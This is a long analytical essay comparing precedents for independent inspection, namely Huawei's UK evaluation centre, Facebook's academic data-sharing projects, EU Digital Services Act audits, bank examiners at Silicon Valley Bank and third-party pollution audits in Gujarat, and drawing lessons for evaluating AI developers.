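Network equipment runs binaries, which are sequences of machine instructions that people can hardly read. A program called a compiler produces them from source code. Inspectors who have approved the source code therefore know little about the network unless they can show that its binaries came from that source. A company could deliberately show them clean code and ship something else, or carelessly lose track of what it had shipped.

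The usual solution is a reproducible build. The inspectors compile the source code themselves, with the same tools and settings as the manufacturer, and compare the result with the binary that customers install. The two need not be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. This works only if the same source and tools reliably produce the same program.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because the Huawei team had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised complete code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. The inspectors noticed that every new package contained more code than the old one, which meant they had been working from incomplete code for years.

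The centre still could not reproduce the builds. Huawei compiled its software on machines that still contained remnants of earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same input. The centre and Huawei chose four products for a trial. By July 2018 they had succeeded with one, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), but no operator could install that version. The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. Huawei then promised to provide matching code for all its official releases to British operators from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei treated each match as a special project for Britain rather than part of its normal process.

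Even a perfect match would have covered only one version of one product. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. A match also shows only that the inspectors' findings apply to the equipment in use, not that the program is any good.

AI inspectors have the same problem when they test one version of a model and the public uses another. After the test, the developer may train the model further, compress it to run more cheaply, rewrite the hidden instructions it receives with each conversation, or change the filters around it, all without renaming the product. Any of these changes can affect how the product responds to a dangerous request, so a report that was accurate about the tested version may be wrong about the one on sale, even if nobody intended to deceive. Safeguards can also differ between places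 at the same time, as they did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Checking is easier for AI in one respect, because a model's weights are a file, and an inspector with two copies can compare them directly without repeating the training. British operators had Huawei's equipment in their own networks, where inspectors could get at the binary, but most people use a leading AI model by sending text to the developer's computers, and have no file to compare. An inspector can repeat the tests on the public version, which should reveal large changes in behaviour but may miss rare ones. Beyond that, the inspector has to trust the developer or obtain proof, perhaps cryptographic, of which model is running.

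### What the board reported

The early reports were favourable. In 2015 the board concluded that the centre had met its duty to provide assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and its *oversight board annual report 2017* (2017).

In July 2018 the board lowered this to "only limited assurance". One reason was that the inspectors could not match the source code to the binaries, a problem the board had described a year earlier without changing its overall conclusion. The other was that many products depended on another company's old operating system, whose existing support would end in 2020, before Huawei planned to retire the products. All programs on that system shared the same memory, so an attacker who broke into one could take over the rest.

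The *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was much harsher. The board found that Huawei had made "no material progress" on the previous year's problems, and said the centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators during 2018. The inspectors had compared two versions of Huawei's 4G base station software to find out whether the company's engineering was improving.

The comparison included OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use for encryption. A well-run project keeps one current copy so that programmers can fix any flaw in a single place. The older version of Huawei's software contained 70 complete copies of four releases, as well as 304 partial copies. The newer version had only six complete and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

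The inspectors also counted calls to functions that copy data without checking whether it fits, which can let an attacker overwrite memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions. In the software on one circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11% of direct calls to memory-copying functions and about 22% of those to text-copying functions used unsafe versions. In some places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. The oversight board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

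Huawei's response did not reassure the board, which had asked for a plan to repair this one product. The NCSC found neither the first plan nor a second presentation credible. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, which the board described as an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. The British authorities had been demanding better control of Huawei's builds since 2010. When the centre described many of the same faults in 2016, Huawei rejected its findings.

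The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, went further and presented the report as confirmation that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). But the board had given an opinion only about the defects the inspectors found, in code that they mostly could not match to the equipment in use. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that nobody could search so much code and be sure of finding everything.

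The board saw "limited progress" during 2019. That year the inspectors found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment, and operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws, but the fix added a command that switched off other protections. By December, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the circuit boards that ran the old operating system.

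The *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that repairs went better in 2020. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported, and only a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed attention. But inspection had not changed the way Huawei wrote software, and the centre found no overall improvement in the software's quality.

### Independence from the company that paid

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. The government paid for the audit, but the board's chair and its deputy chair from Huawei both had to approve the auditor. Security-cleared auditors examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and checked whether Huawei had supplied code and equipment on time. They did not assess the inspectors' skill, which the NCSC reviewed separately, or whether the arrangement was a good idea.

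They found no major problems, but the smaller ones show where a company could apply pressure. Huawei often delivered material late, including for six of nine hardware requests in 2020. In 2019 Huawei received three reports of low-impact flaws before the NCSC and the operators did, and the centre changed its software to prevent this from happening again. The letter authorising the centre's managing director to control its budget and staff expired in December 2020, before Huawei had issued a new one. In 2021 the board itself raised a more serious matter, a contractual issue that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre inspected.

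The published findings are good evidence that the inspectors were candid, which an audit of procedures cannot prove. Huawei paid for inspections that produced hundreds of reports of flaws and a public verdict that its engineering was seriously and systematically defective. Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to the text. The centre's main achievement was to give the operators and the NCSC detailed knowledge of the equipment's weaknesses, without which the board could not have offered even limited assurance.

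Experiments with other kinds of auditor suggest that it is often harmful for a company to pay its inspectors. In Huawei's case, GCHQ controlled the inspectors' clearances, led the choice of their managers and chaired the board that published the results. The operators received the findings directly, so Huawei could not suppress them. Huawei also had a large market to protect. An AI developer that invites inspectors in on its own terms may face none of these constraints.

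The board had no power over what operators bought. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems the board had reported in 2017. It expected to upgrade to a version the centre could evaluate, but a year later it had not.

### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, after the critical reports of 2018 and 2019 had been published, the British government completed a review of the telecoms supply chain. It set restrictions for operators that used high-risk suppliers but did not ban Huawei. Huawei's presence depended on safeguards that included the centre's continued work. The board had noted in 2019 that its conclusions were only part of the evidence for this review.

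The United States had placed Huawei on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019. In May 2020 it tightened the restrictions by changing its rules on products made abroad with American technology. The British government reviewed the effects and announced on 14 July that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The board said it had no input into the 2020 policy decisions.

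The American sanctions were therefore the immediate cause. The government had known about Huawei's poor engineering in January and had judged the risk manageable. The sanctions changed that judgement partly because they made inspection harder. Huawei was already replacing American components, and the centre expected to need more time and new skills to analyse the redesigned hardware. The NCSC feared that, after the rule change, it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. Earlier findings probably added to this concern, since they gave the NCSC little reason to trust Huawei's engineering in uninspected products. It is unclear from the sequence of events how much ministers also wanted to satisfy Washington.

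The sanctions also hindered the inspectors directly. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was on the American blacklist too and had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company, which Huawei still indirectly owned.

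## Academic access to Facebook's data and the European rules that followed

In 2018 Facebook agreed to let academics study its data through an intermediary that it neither owned nor paid, whereas Huawei did both for its evaluation centre. Gary King of Harvard University and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford University designed the arrangement, which they named Social Science One, in the days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had obtained data about Facebook's users and sold it to a political consultancy. Facebook was therefore under pressure to open itself to scrutiny, but had also just seen the harm that sharing data with an academic could do.

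Facebook delivered the promised data more than a year late, and with a serious error. By then King and Persily were asking governments to require such access. The European Union did so for the largest platforms in the Digital Services Act of 2022.

### Access for some, publication for others

To interpret a company's data, a researcher needs to know how the company collected them and how its products worked at the time, and much of that is secret. Companies shared this information with employees and consultants, who usually needed permission to publish. University researchers could publish freely but rarely got the data. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, proposed giving one group of academics access to the company's information and another group the freedom to publish.

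A commission of senior academics would question Facebook's staff and see whatever data and systems it needed. The members who did this signed non-disclosure agreements and agreed not to publish on what they saw without the company's approval. They also could not apply for the project's grants. These terms protected Facebook's secrets and kept the members from using inside knowledge to advance their own research.

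Other scholars would apply for data to study particular questions and publish without Facebook's approval. The company kept only a limited check for confidential or personal data, as Nayak explained in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* (2020). Outside experts reviewed the applications, but the commission made the final decision because only its members knew which topics involved a secret lawsuit or an unannounced product. The commission could turn down such a proposal before it gave Facebook a reason to abandon the whole project.

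Pasquale had not settled who would pay the members of his council. King and Persily got funding from eight foundations with different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network. The foundations pooled their money so that no scholar depended on Facebook or on a single donor. They also paid the commission members who had signed agreements. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, distributed the grants.

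The commission could not force Facebook to hand anything over. If the company withheld information the commission needed, the commission's only sanction was to announce this publicly. It was required to do so and did not need the company's permission.

Facebook kept a good deal of control. It chose the two co-chairs jointly with the foundations, the general topic needed its agreement, and it could stop a project that threatened its legal position, its users' privacy or its ability to compete. Facebook described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning it would deal with future elections. The dataset it eventually released began in January 2017, two months after the American election that had caused most of the controversy.

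In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) considered the model reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals, but not necessarily for other data.

### Twenty months instead of two

Facebook promised the data in July 2018, and King and Persily expected the work to take about two months. A year later, 83 scholars had won grants but had only part of the data they needed. On 27 August 2019, the foundations recommended closing the project if Facebook did not deliver by 30 September. Nelson (2019) reported in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that some scholars could not complete the research that reviewers had approved. The council promised to pay their grants in full anyway.

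Facebook missed the deadline but did provide a reduced dataset, which according to Social Science One covered about 32 million web links and how often people had shared them publicly. The dataset left out how many people had seen each link, which scholars need to know to measure the reach of a false story. The foundations ended their support. One donor, John Arnold, wrote that "little could be learned" from the data, as reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019).

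On 11 December the project's European advisers and both co-chairs complained publicly, as the model allowed. In a statement published by Social Science One, they called the situation untenable and doubted that the project could make substantial progress in its current form.

Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, showing how many people had seen, clicked on or shared each one, by country, month, age and gender. Sixty researchers at 30 universities received access. By then, the company had spent more than $11 million on the project and assigned over 20 full-time staff to it. The complaints and the loss of funding may have made Facebook work faster, but it had already started building the system before then.

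In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily attribute most of the delay to a dispute about privacy law. Facebook sometimes argued that European law and a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing records of individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that they would not have to pay if they were wrong, whereas Facebook had just been fined $5 billion. The commission had no way to settle the question, so Facebook's cautious reading prevailed.

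The two sides compromised on differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. In its simplest form, the method ensures that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The designers choose ε, and a smaller value gives more noise and more privacy. The noise hides a single person's click but makes little difference to the total for a link with a million views, so it affects studies of small groups most. King and Persily warned that researchers who ignored the noise would reach biased conclusions, and helped to produce software that corrects for it.

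### The missing half of American users

On 10 September 2021 Facebook admitted to the researchers that the dataset left out roughly half of its US users. The company had broken down the US figures by political leaning, which it inferred from the political pages people engaged with, and had accidentally dropped everyone whose leaning it could not detect. Figures for other countries were unaffected, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

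Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, had found the problem by comparing the dataset with Facebook's published figures on its most popular posts. Smith reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (2021) that researchers complained they had lost months of work and that doctorates were at risk. One feared that Facebook was deliberately undermining them.

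At least one team's main result held after the error was corrected. In an addendum to an earlier research note, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) recalculated the proportion of clicks on Facebook links that went to false news. The dataset exaggerated this proportion even without the error, because it excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares, and false stories that people see are more likely to reach that threshold. The proportion was 10% in the original data, 7% in the corrected data and 2.5% in a separate representative sample. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against deliberate sabotage.

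The commission could probably have caught this error. Both co-chairs had worked on the dataset and co-wrote its official description, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020). Adding up the American figures and comparing them with Facebook's own totals should have revealed that half the users were missing, a gap too large for random noise to hide. Giglietto made a similar comparison with public figures.

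A smaller or better hidden error would have been much harder to find. The scholars saw tables that Facebook had computed from about a billion gigabytes of raw records. Nobody could tell from the tables alone whether the company had dropped 2% of its users or put some of them in the wrong country. Giglietto's method worked because Facebook had released two sets of figures that disagreed. It would have failed if both had contained the same mistake. To rule out a shared mistake, the commission would have had to recompute samples of the tables from the raw records, much as Huawei's inspectors tried to rebuild its software from the source code. King and Persily had wanted the commission to certify the data, but their plan included no procedure for checking the data.

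In a December 2019 statement, the European advisers had already pointed out that every finding depended on trusting the platforms to have supplied complete and accurate data. They called for independent auditors to verify the data. Giglietto was among those who signed the statement.

### The joint study of the 2020 election

In 2020 researchers inside Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, began a second project with Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Fifteen more academics joined them. The academics worked directly with Meta's researchers rather than through a commission, and could change what consenting users saw.

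Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They proposed the questions and designs, which Meta could reject only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Academic lead authors had the final say over the text, and Meta could not censor findings, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

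The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, some users saw the newest posts first instead of posts ranked by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on Facebook, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in their feeds rose by 68.8%. But after three months, their political attitudes did not differ significantly from those of other participants.

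The project also had an outside observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews with the two teams. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but thought it a poor model for the future because the academics had only "independence by permission". He explained why in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

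The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They could have gained access by becoming temporary Meta employees, but declined in order to stay independent. Meta's staff ran the analyses instead, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen.

They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably volunteer nothing. One team asked for data on who followed whom and believed it could not have them. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that it would have been possible to provide such data, and that another team was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

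Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The recommendation may have been innocent, since experiments were also the quickest to analyse. Many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarization. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, wrote that the papers added to evidence that the platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal, adding that no serious scholar had called social media the only cause.

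Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having full operational and intellectual independence. Neil Malhotra, one of the lead authors, also insisted his team had been independent. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, he argued that the alternatives were to wait for the law to change, which he thought unwise, or not to do the research.

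This is a good defence of the decision to take part, and Wagner agreed that the academics could not have done the work without Meta. It does not answer his main complaint, that the company decided whether such a study took place, in which country and with which data. Tucker's later work supports that complaint. A commentary he wrote with Jenny Allen dealt with experiments that do not need a platform's consent, and *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, explains that platforms rarely agree to collaborate.

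### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Researchers' access to platform data used to depend on the company's permission, but the Digital Services Act makes it a legal duty for large platforms. The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) puts their number at about 25 in September 2026. These services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and to children.

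Article 37 requires each of these companies to have its compliance independently audited at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the Act excludes auditors who have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

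The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or justify its refusal. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may publish a version without confidential information, but must send regulators the full text and explain the cuts. A public body can therefore always read the material withheld from the public, an arrangement Liam Byrne requested from Anthropic on behalf of his parliamentary committee.

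The European Commission brought the first 19 services under these rules in April 2023. Their first audits were due in 2024, and further rounds followed in 2025 and 2026. In the first round, Meta and Google both hired Ernst & Young, the firm that had checked the independence of Huawei's evaluation centre. The audits also cover a company's duties to researchers, so they could provide some of the verification that Giglietto and his colleagues had asked for. However, they mainly check whether the company obeys the Act, and a company can pass even if its effect on elections is unknown.

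### How a researcher applies for data

Article 40 lets outside researchers study the risks themselves. A national regulator, known as the Digital Services Coordinator, takes over the commission's task of choosing them. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the decision. For Meta and several other large companies, that is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. An application goes through these steps:

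1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. If so, she applies directly to the platform.
2. For internal data, she prepares an application to a regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and be able to keep the data secure and confidential. She must also show that she needs the data, that the project concerns systemic risks in the European Union, and that she will publish the results free of charge. Platforms publish catalogues of their data, but she may ask for things that the catalogues leave out.
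3. She applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in her own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards it, or directly to the regulator responsible for the platform.
4. The responsible regulator decides whether she qualifies and how she may use the data, for example whether she receives a copy or works on a secure system. The platform can suggest a method, but under the European Commission's detailed rules of 2025 the suggestion does not bind the regulator. If satisfied, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
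5. The platform has 15 days to object, on one of two grounds. It can show that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.
6. The regulator decides on the objection within another 15 days.
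7. The researcher does the study and publishes it. If she stops meeting the conditions, the regulator can end her access.

When a company claims trade secrecy, the claim therefore leads to a negotiation over the form of access, and someone outside the company makes the final decision. Social Science One had no such outside arbiter when Facebook's lawyers refused to share individual records.

The Act does less about the other difficulties Wagner described. Platforms do not have to list all their data in the catalogues, so a researcher may still fail to ask for something important. Article 40 gives access to data but does not require platforms to run experiments, so it would not have produced the 2020 election study.

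### The first applications and disputes

The procedure opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had yet obtained access. National regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start, an official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The applications were still being assessed, so the rule on trade secrets had not yet been tested.

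Platforms and researchers may also disagree about what counts as data, which the Act does not define. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) found that platforms tend to take it to mean aggregated, anonymous figures in datasets they have already prepared. Scholars who want to read actual posts need more than that. Meta had already been reluctant to allow such work in the 2020 study.

The disputes before the European Commission by then concerned the simpler right to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, in its first penalty under the Act. It also accepted binding commitments from AliExpress. Social Science One could only complain publicly when Facebook failed to deliver, whereas the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of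 its worldwide annual turnover.

These rules now cover an AI product, ChatGPT, which came under the stricter tier at the end of August 2026, together with Reddit and Roblox (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). The European Commission classed it as a search engine because it can search the web and the Act has no category for AI services. Starting four months after designation, OpenAI will need to commission yearly audits and answer requests from vetted researchers, who could ask, for example, for data on how often ChatGPT misinforms voters. But the Act covers only services that the public uses, so it doesn't apply to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, though the separate EU AI Act may apply to some of them.

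## Bank examiners and paid auditors as precedents

Anthropic has likened the METR staff working inside the company to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who monitor a single large bank year-round. Examiners see a bank's most sensitive records and publish almost nothing about them. Unlike METR, they do not need the consent of the company they inspect.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share bank examinations with state regulators. Federal law lets their examiners enter a bank, read its records and question its staff under oath. An examiner who finds a fault can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if the fault is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank does not correct the fault, the regulator can negotiate an informal agreement, issue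 a formal order, impose fines or remove managers.

Bank examiners' findings and ratings are confidential supervisory information. Both the examiner and the bank must keep them confidential, so a bank may not advertise even a good rating. Banks have generally needed the regulator's permission to show such information to outsiders. In 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed to drop that requirement in some circumstances, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

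Banks pay for much of this supervision through fees, but the regulator sets the fee and a bank cannot withhold it after a bad finding. Banks can still choose their regulator to some extent, because a bank can change its main regulator by changing its charter.

### What carries over to a private evaluator

Like a bank examiner, a private evaluator who works inside an AI company for months can learn how it operates and notice when practice departs from policy. Staff may informally mention problems they would never put in a report. The evaluator is also tempted, as examiners are, to become too friendly with the people under inspection, and holds secrets that thieves want. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had read officials' emails about banks' finances. Regulators have since agreed to send and store less of the most sensitive material and to read some of it at the bank instead (Sanneh,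 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). Pasquale had proposed reading rooms for search engines' secrets for much the same reason.

The legal powers do not carry over.

| | Bank examiner | Private evaluator admitted by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Has a legal right to enter | Needs the company's agreement, which the company can decline to renew |
| Evidence | Can demand records and testimony | Sees what the contract covers and what staff provide |
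| Lawyers' advice | A bank can share it with a regulator and still keep it from opponents in court | A company that shares it may lose that protection |
| After a bad finding | Can order changes and punish refusal | Can try to persuade the company or, if the contract allows, tell the public |
| Publication | Reveals little about individual banks | Can publish whatever the contract permits |

A private evaluator is therefore weaker than an examiner inside the company but may have more to say outside it.

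*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, transport and healthcare. All of them gave auditors some way to reach confidential information, which outside inspectors of AI had struggled to get. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify and outsiders could suffer serious harm. It concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. The study showed who inspects what but did not measure which arrangements work best.

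### What the examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion from selling some of those bonds, and the next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general quoted by beSpacific.

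The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. SVB and its parent company had 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, which the credit union group CCUL said was three times the average for similar banks. Twelve required immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

About a dozen of the findings concerned information technology, which did not cause the bank's failure, so the total is less informative than it looks. Six findings, all from November 2021, concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who withdraw their money. Only one, from November 2022, concerned interest rate risk. It criticised the bank's modelling and was in the less urgent category.

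In May 2022 the examiners found that SVB's board had not overseen its managers effectively and that the bank's internal auditors had left gaps. By 1 December, customers had moved out a net $49 billion that year, 12.5% of their balances. That day the examiners sent senior Fed officials a memo about how SVB would cope with a recession. They warned that the bank would take substantial losses if it had to sell its bonds to pay depositors, as it did three months later.

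The examiners had seen the main problems that caused the bank to fail but had not understood how dangerous they were in combination. They rated the bank's liquidity "strong", the best of five grades, until August 2022, and then lowered it only to "satisfactory". They rated its sensitivity to market risk "satisfactory" until it failed.

The public could not learn any of this, because the findings, the ratings and the memo were confidential supervisory information. Investors could see from SVB's accounts that its bonds had lost more than $15 billion in value by the end of 2022, but not that the Fed had rated the parent company's governance deficient. SVB's auditor, KPMG, approved those accounts two weeks before the bank failed and raised no doubts about its survival. After the failure, the Fed released more than two dozen confidential documents with its review.

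### Why the examiners acted slowly

In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for closer supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was growing fast, therefore stayed under lighter supervision for at least three more years. When it crossed the new threshold in 2021, the Fed had no plan for the change and had to assemble a new team.

That autumn the new team considered rating SVB's governance deficient. The team and other Fed officials decided they didn't have enough support for that rating, partly because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory a few months before. They did not issue the lower rating until August 2022. It should normally have led to an informal agreement requiring SVB to fix the problems, but several agencies had to review the text, and officials waited to see whether further examinations would add to it. The agreement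 was still a draft when SVB failed seven months later.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 staff dropped a planned agreement about SVB's information technology because they expected policymakers not to support it. No written policy required such caution, and according to the review, the effect of this caution on SVB is hard to judge. Resources were also short. Between 2016 and 2022 the assets of American banks grew by 37%, while the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3%.

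The Fed later hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to examine SVB's failure again. In its initial findings of September 2026, the firm blamed a culture of risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Campbell (2026) noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that these findings rested on three earlier government reviews. Senators had already questioned the firm's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), because of its apparent ties to Randal Quarles, the former Fed official who designed the 2019 deregulation.

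The firm interviewed current and former Fed officials for its second report, of 30 November. It found that supervisors had known of major weaknesses months before the failure and had been very active, but had not resolved the central interest rate risk, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). The 2023 review and the new one give different causes for the delay, but both found that examiners with ample legal powers knew of serious weaknesses and did not get them fixed in time.

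In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC narrowed their examinations, telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The long list of technology findings at SVB gives some support to that change. But the examiners' criticism of SVB's board and risk management finally led to the bank's lower rating, and a narrower examination might have missed those problems.

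Legal powers do not protect examiners from their own superiors. Senators have asked the Fed about reports that its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*.

### The fear of bank runs

Regulators keep their findings secret mainly because they fear bank runs. A bank lends or invests most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Depositors who hear that the regulator has doubts will want to withdraw their money before others do, and the bank may have to sell good investments at a loss to pay them. A warning can therefore destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Secrecy also encourages bankers to speak frankly to examiners.

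Even in banking, the risk of runs does not justify keeping everything secret. American regulators publish their formal enforcement orders, and since 2009 the Fed has published stress test results for individual large banks without causing runs. Informal agreements are not published, so the one the Fed was drafting with Silicon Valley Bank would have stayed secret.

Secrecy may also have made SVB's failure more expensive. When the examiners criticised its liquidity planning in November 2021, interest rates were still near zero and the bank could have changed course cheaply. Publishing the criticism then might have forced its managers to act, and investors or journalists could have asked why the Fed had not. By December 2022, publishing the memo might well have started the run.

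AI has no close counterpart to a bank run. A model does not become more dangerous because customers hear of a bad evaluation and stop using it. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps investors, and might cut its safety staff if money ran short, but this harm is slower and less certain than a bank run. The risk of helping attackers justifies delaying publication of a flaw in a model's safeguards until the developer has fixed it, but not keeping the flaw secret permanently. The argument about frankness applies better to AI, since employees may tell an evaluator less if they expect it to appear in a public report.

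### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike bank examiners, many private auditors depend for their income on the goodwill of the firms they audit. An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly this can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

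From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat needed a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid. Auditors could work at the same plant for no more than three consecutive years and could lose their licence for cheating. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

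The sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in and around two industrial cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reformed system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
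- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

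Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with about 5% in the reformed group.

The false reports tended to place plants just below the limit. For particles in smoke, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, whereas the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, and the colleges found 59%.

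The plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, against plants slightly over the limit, but often used them against those more than ten times over, so honest audits gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to change.

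### Which change made the auditors honest

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment shows that the combination worked, but not that paying auditors from a central pool would be enough on its own.

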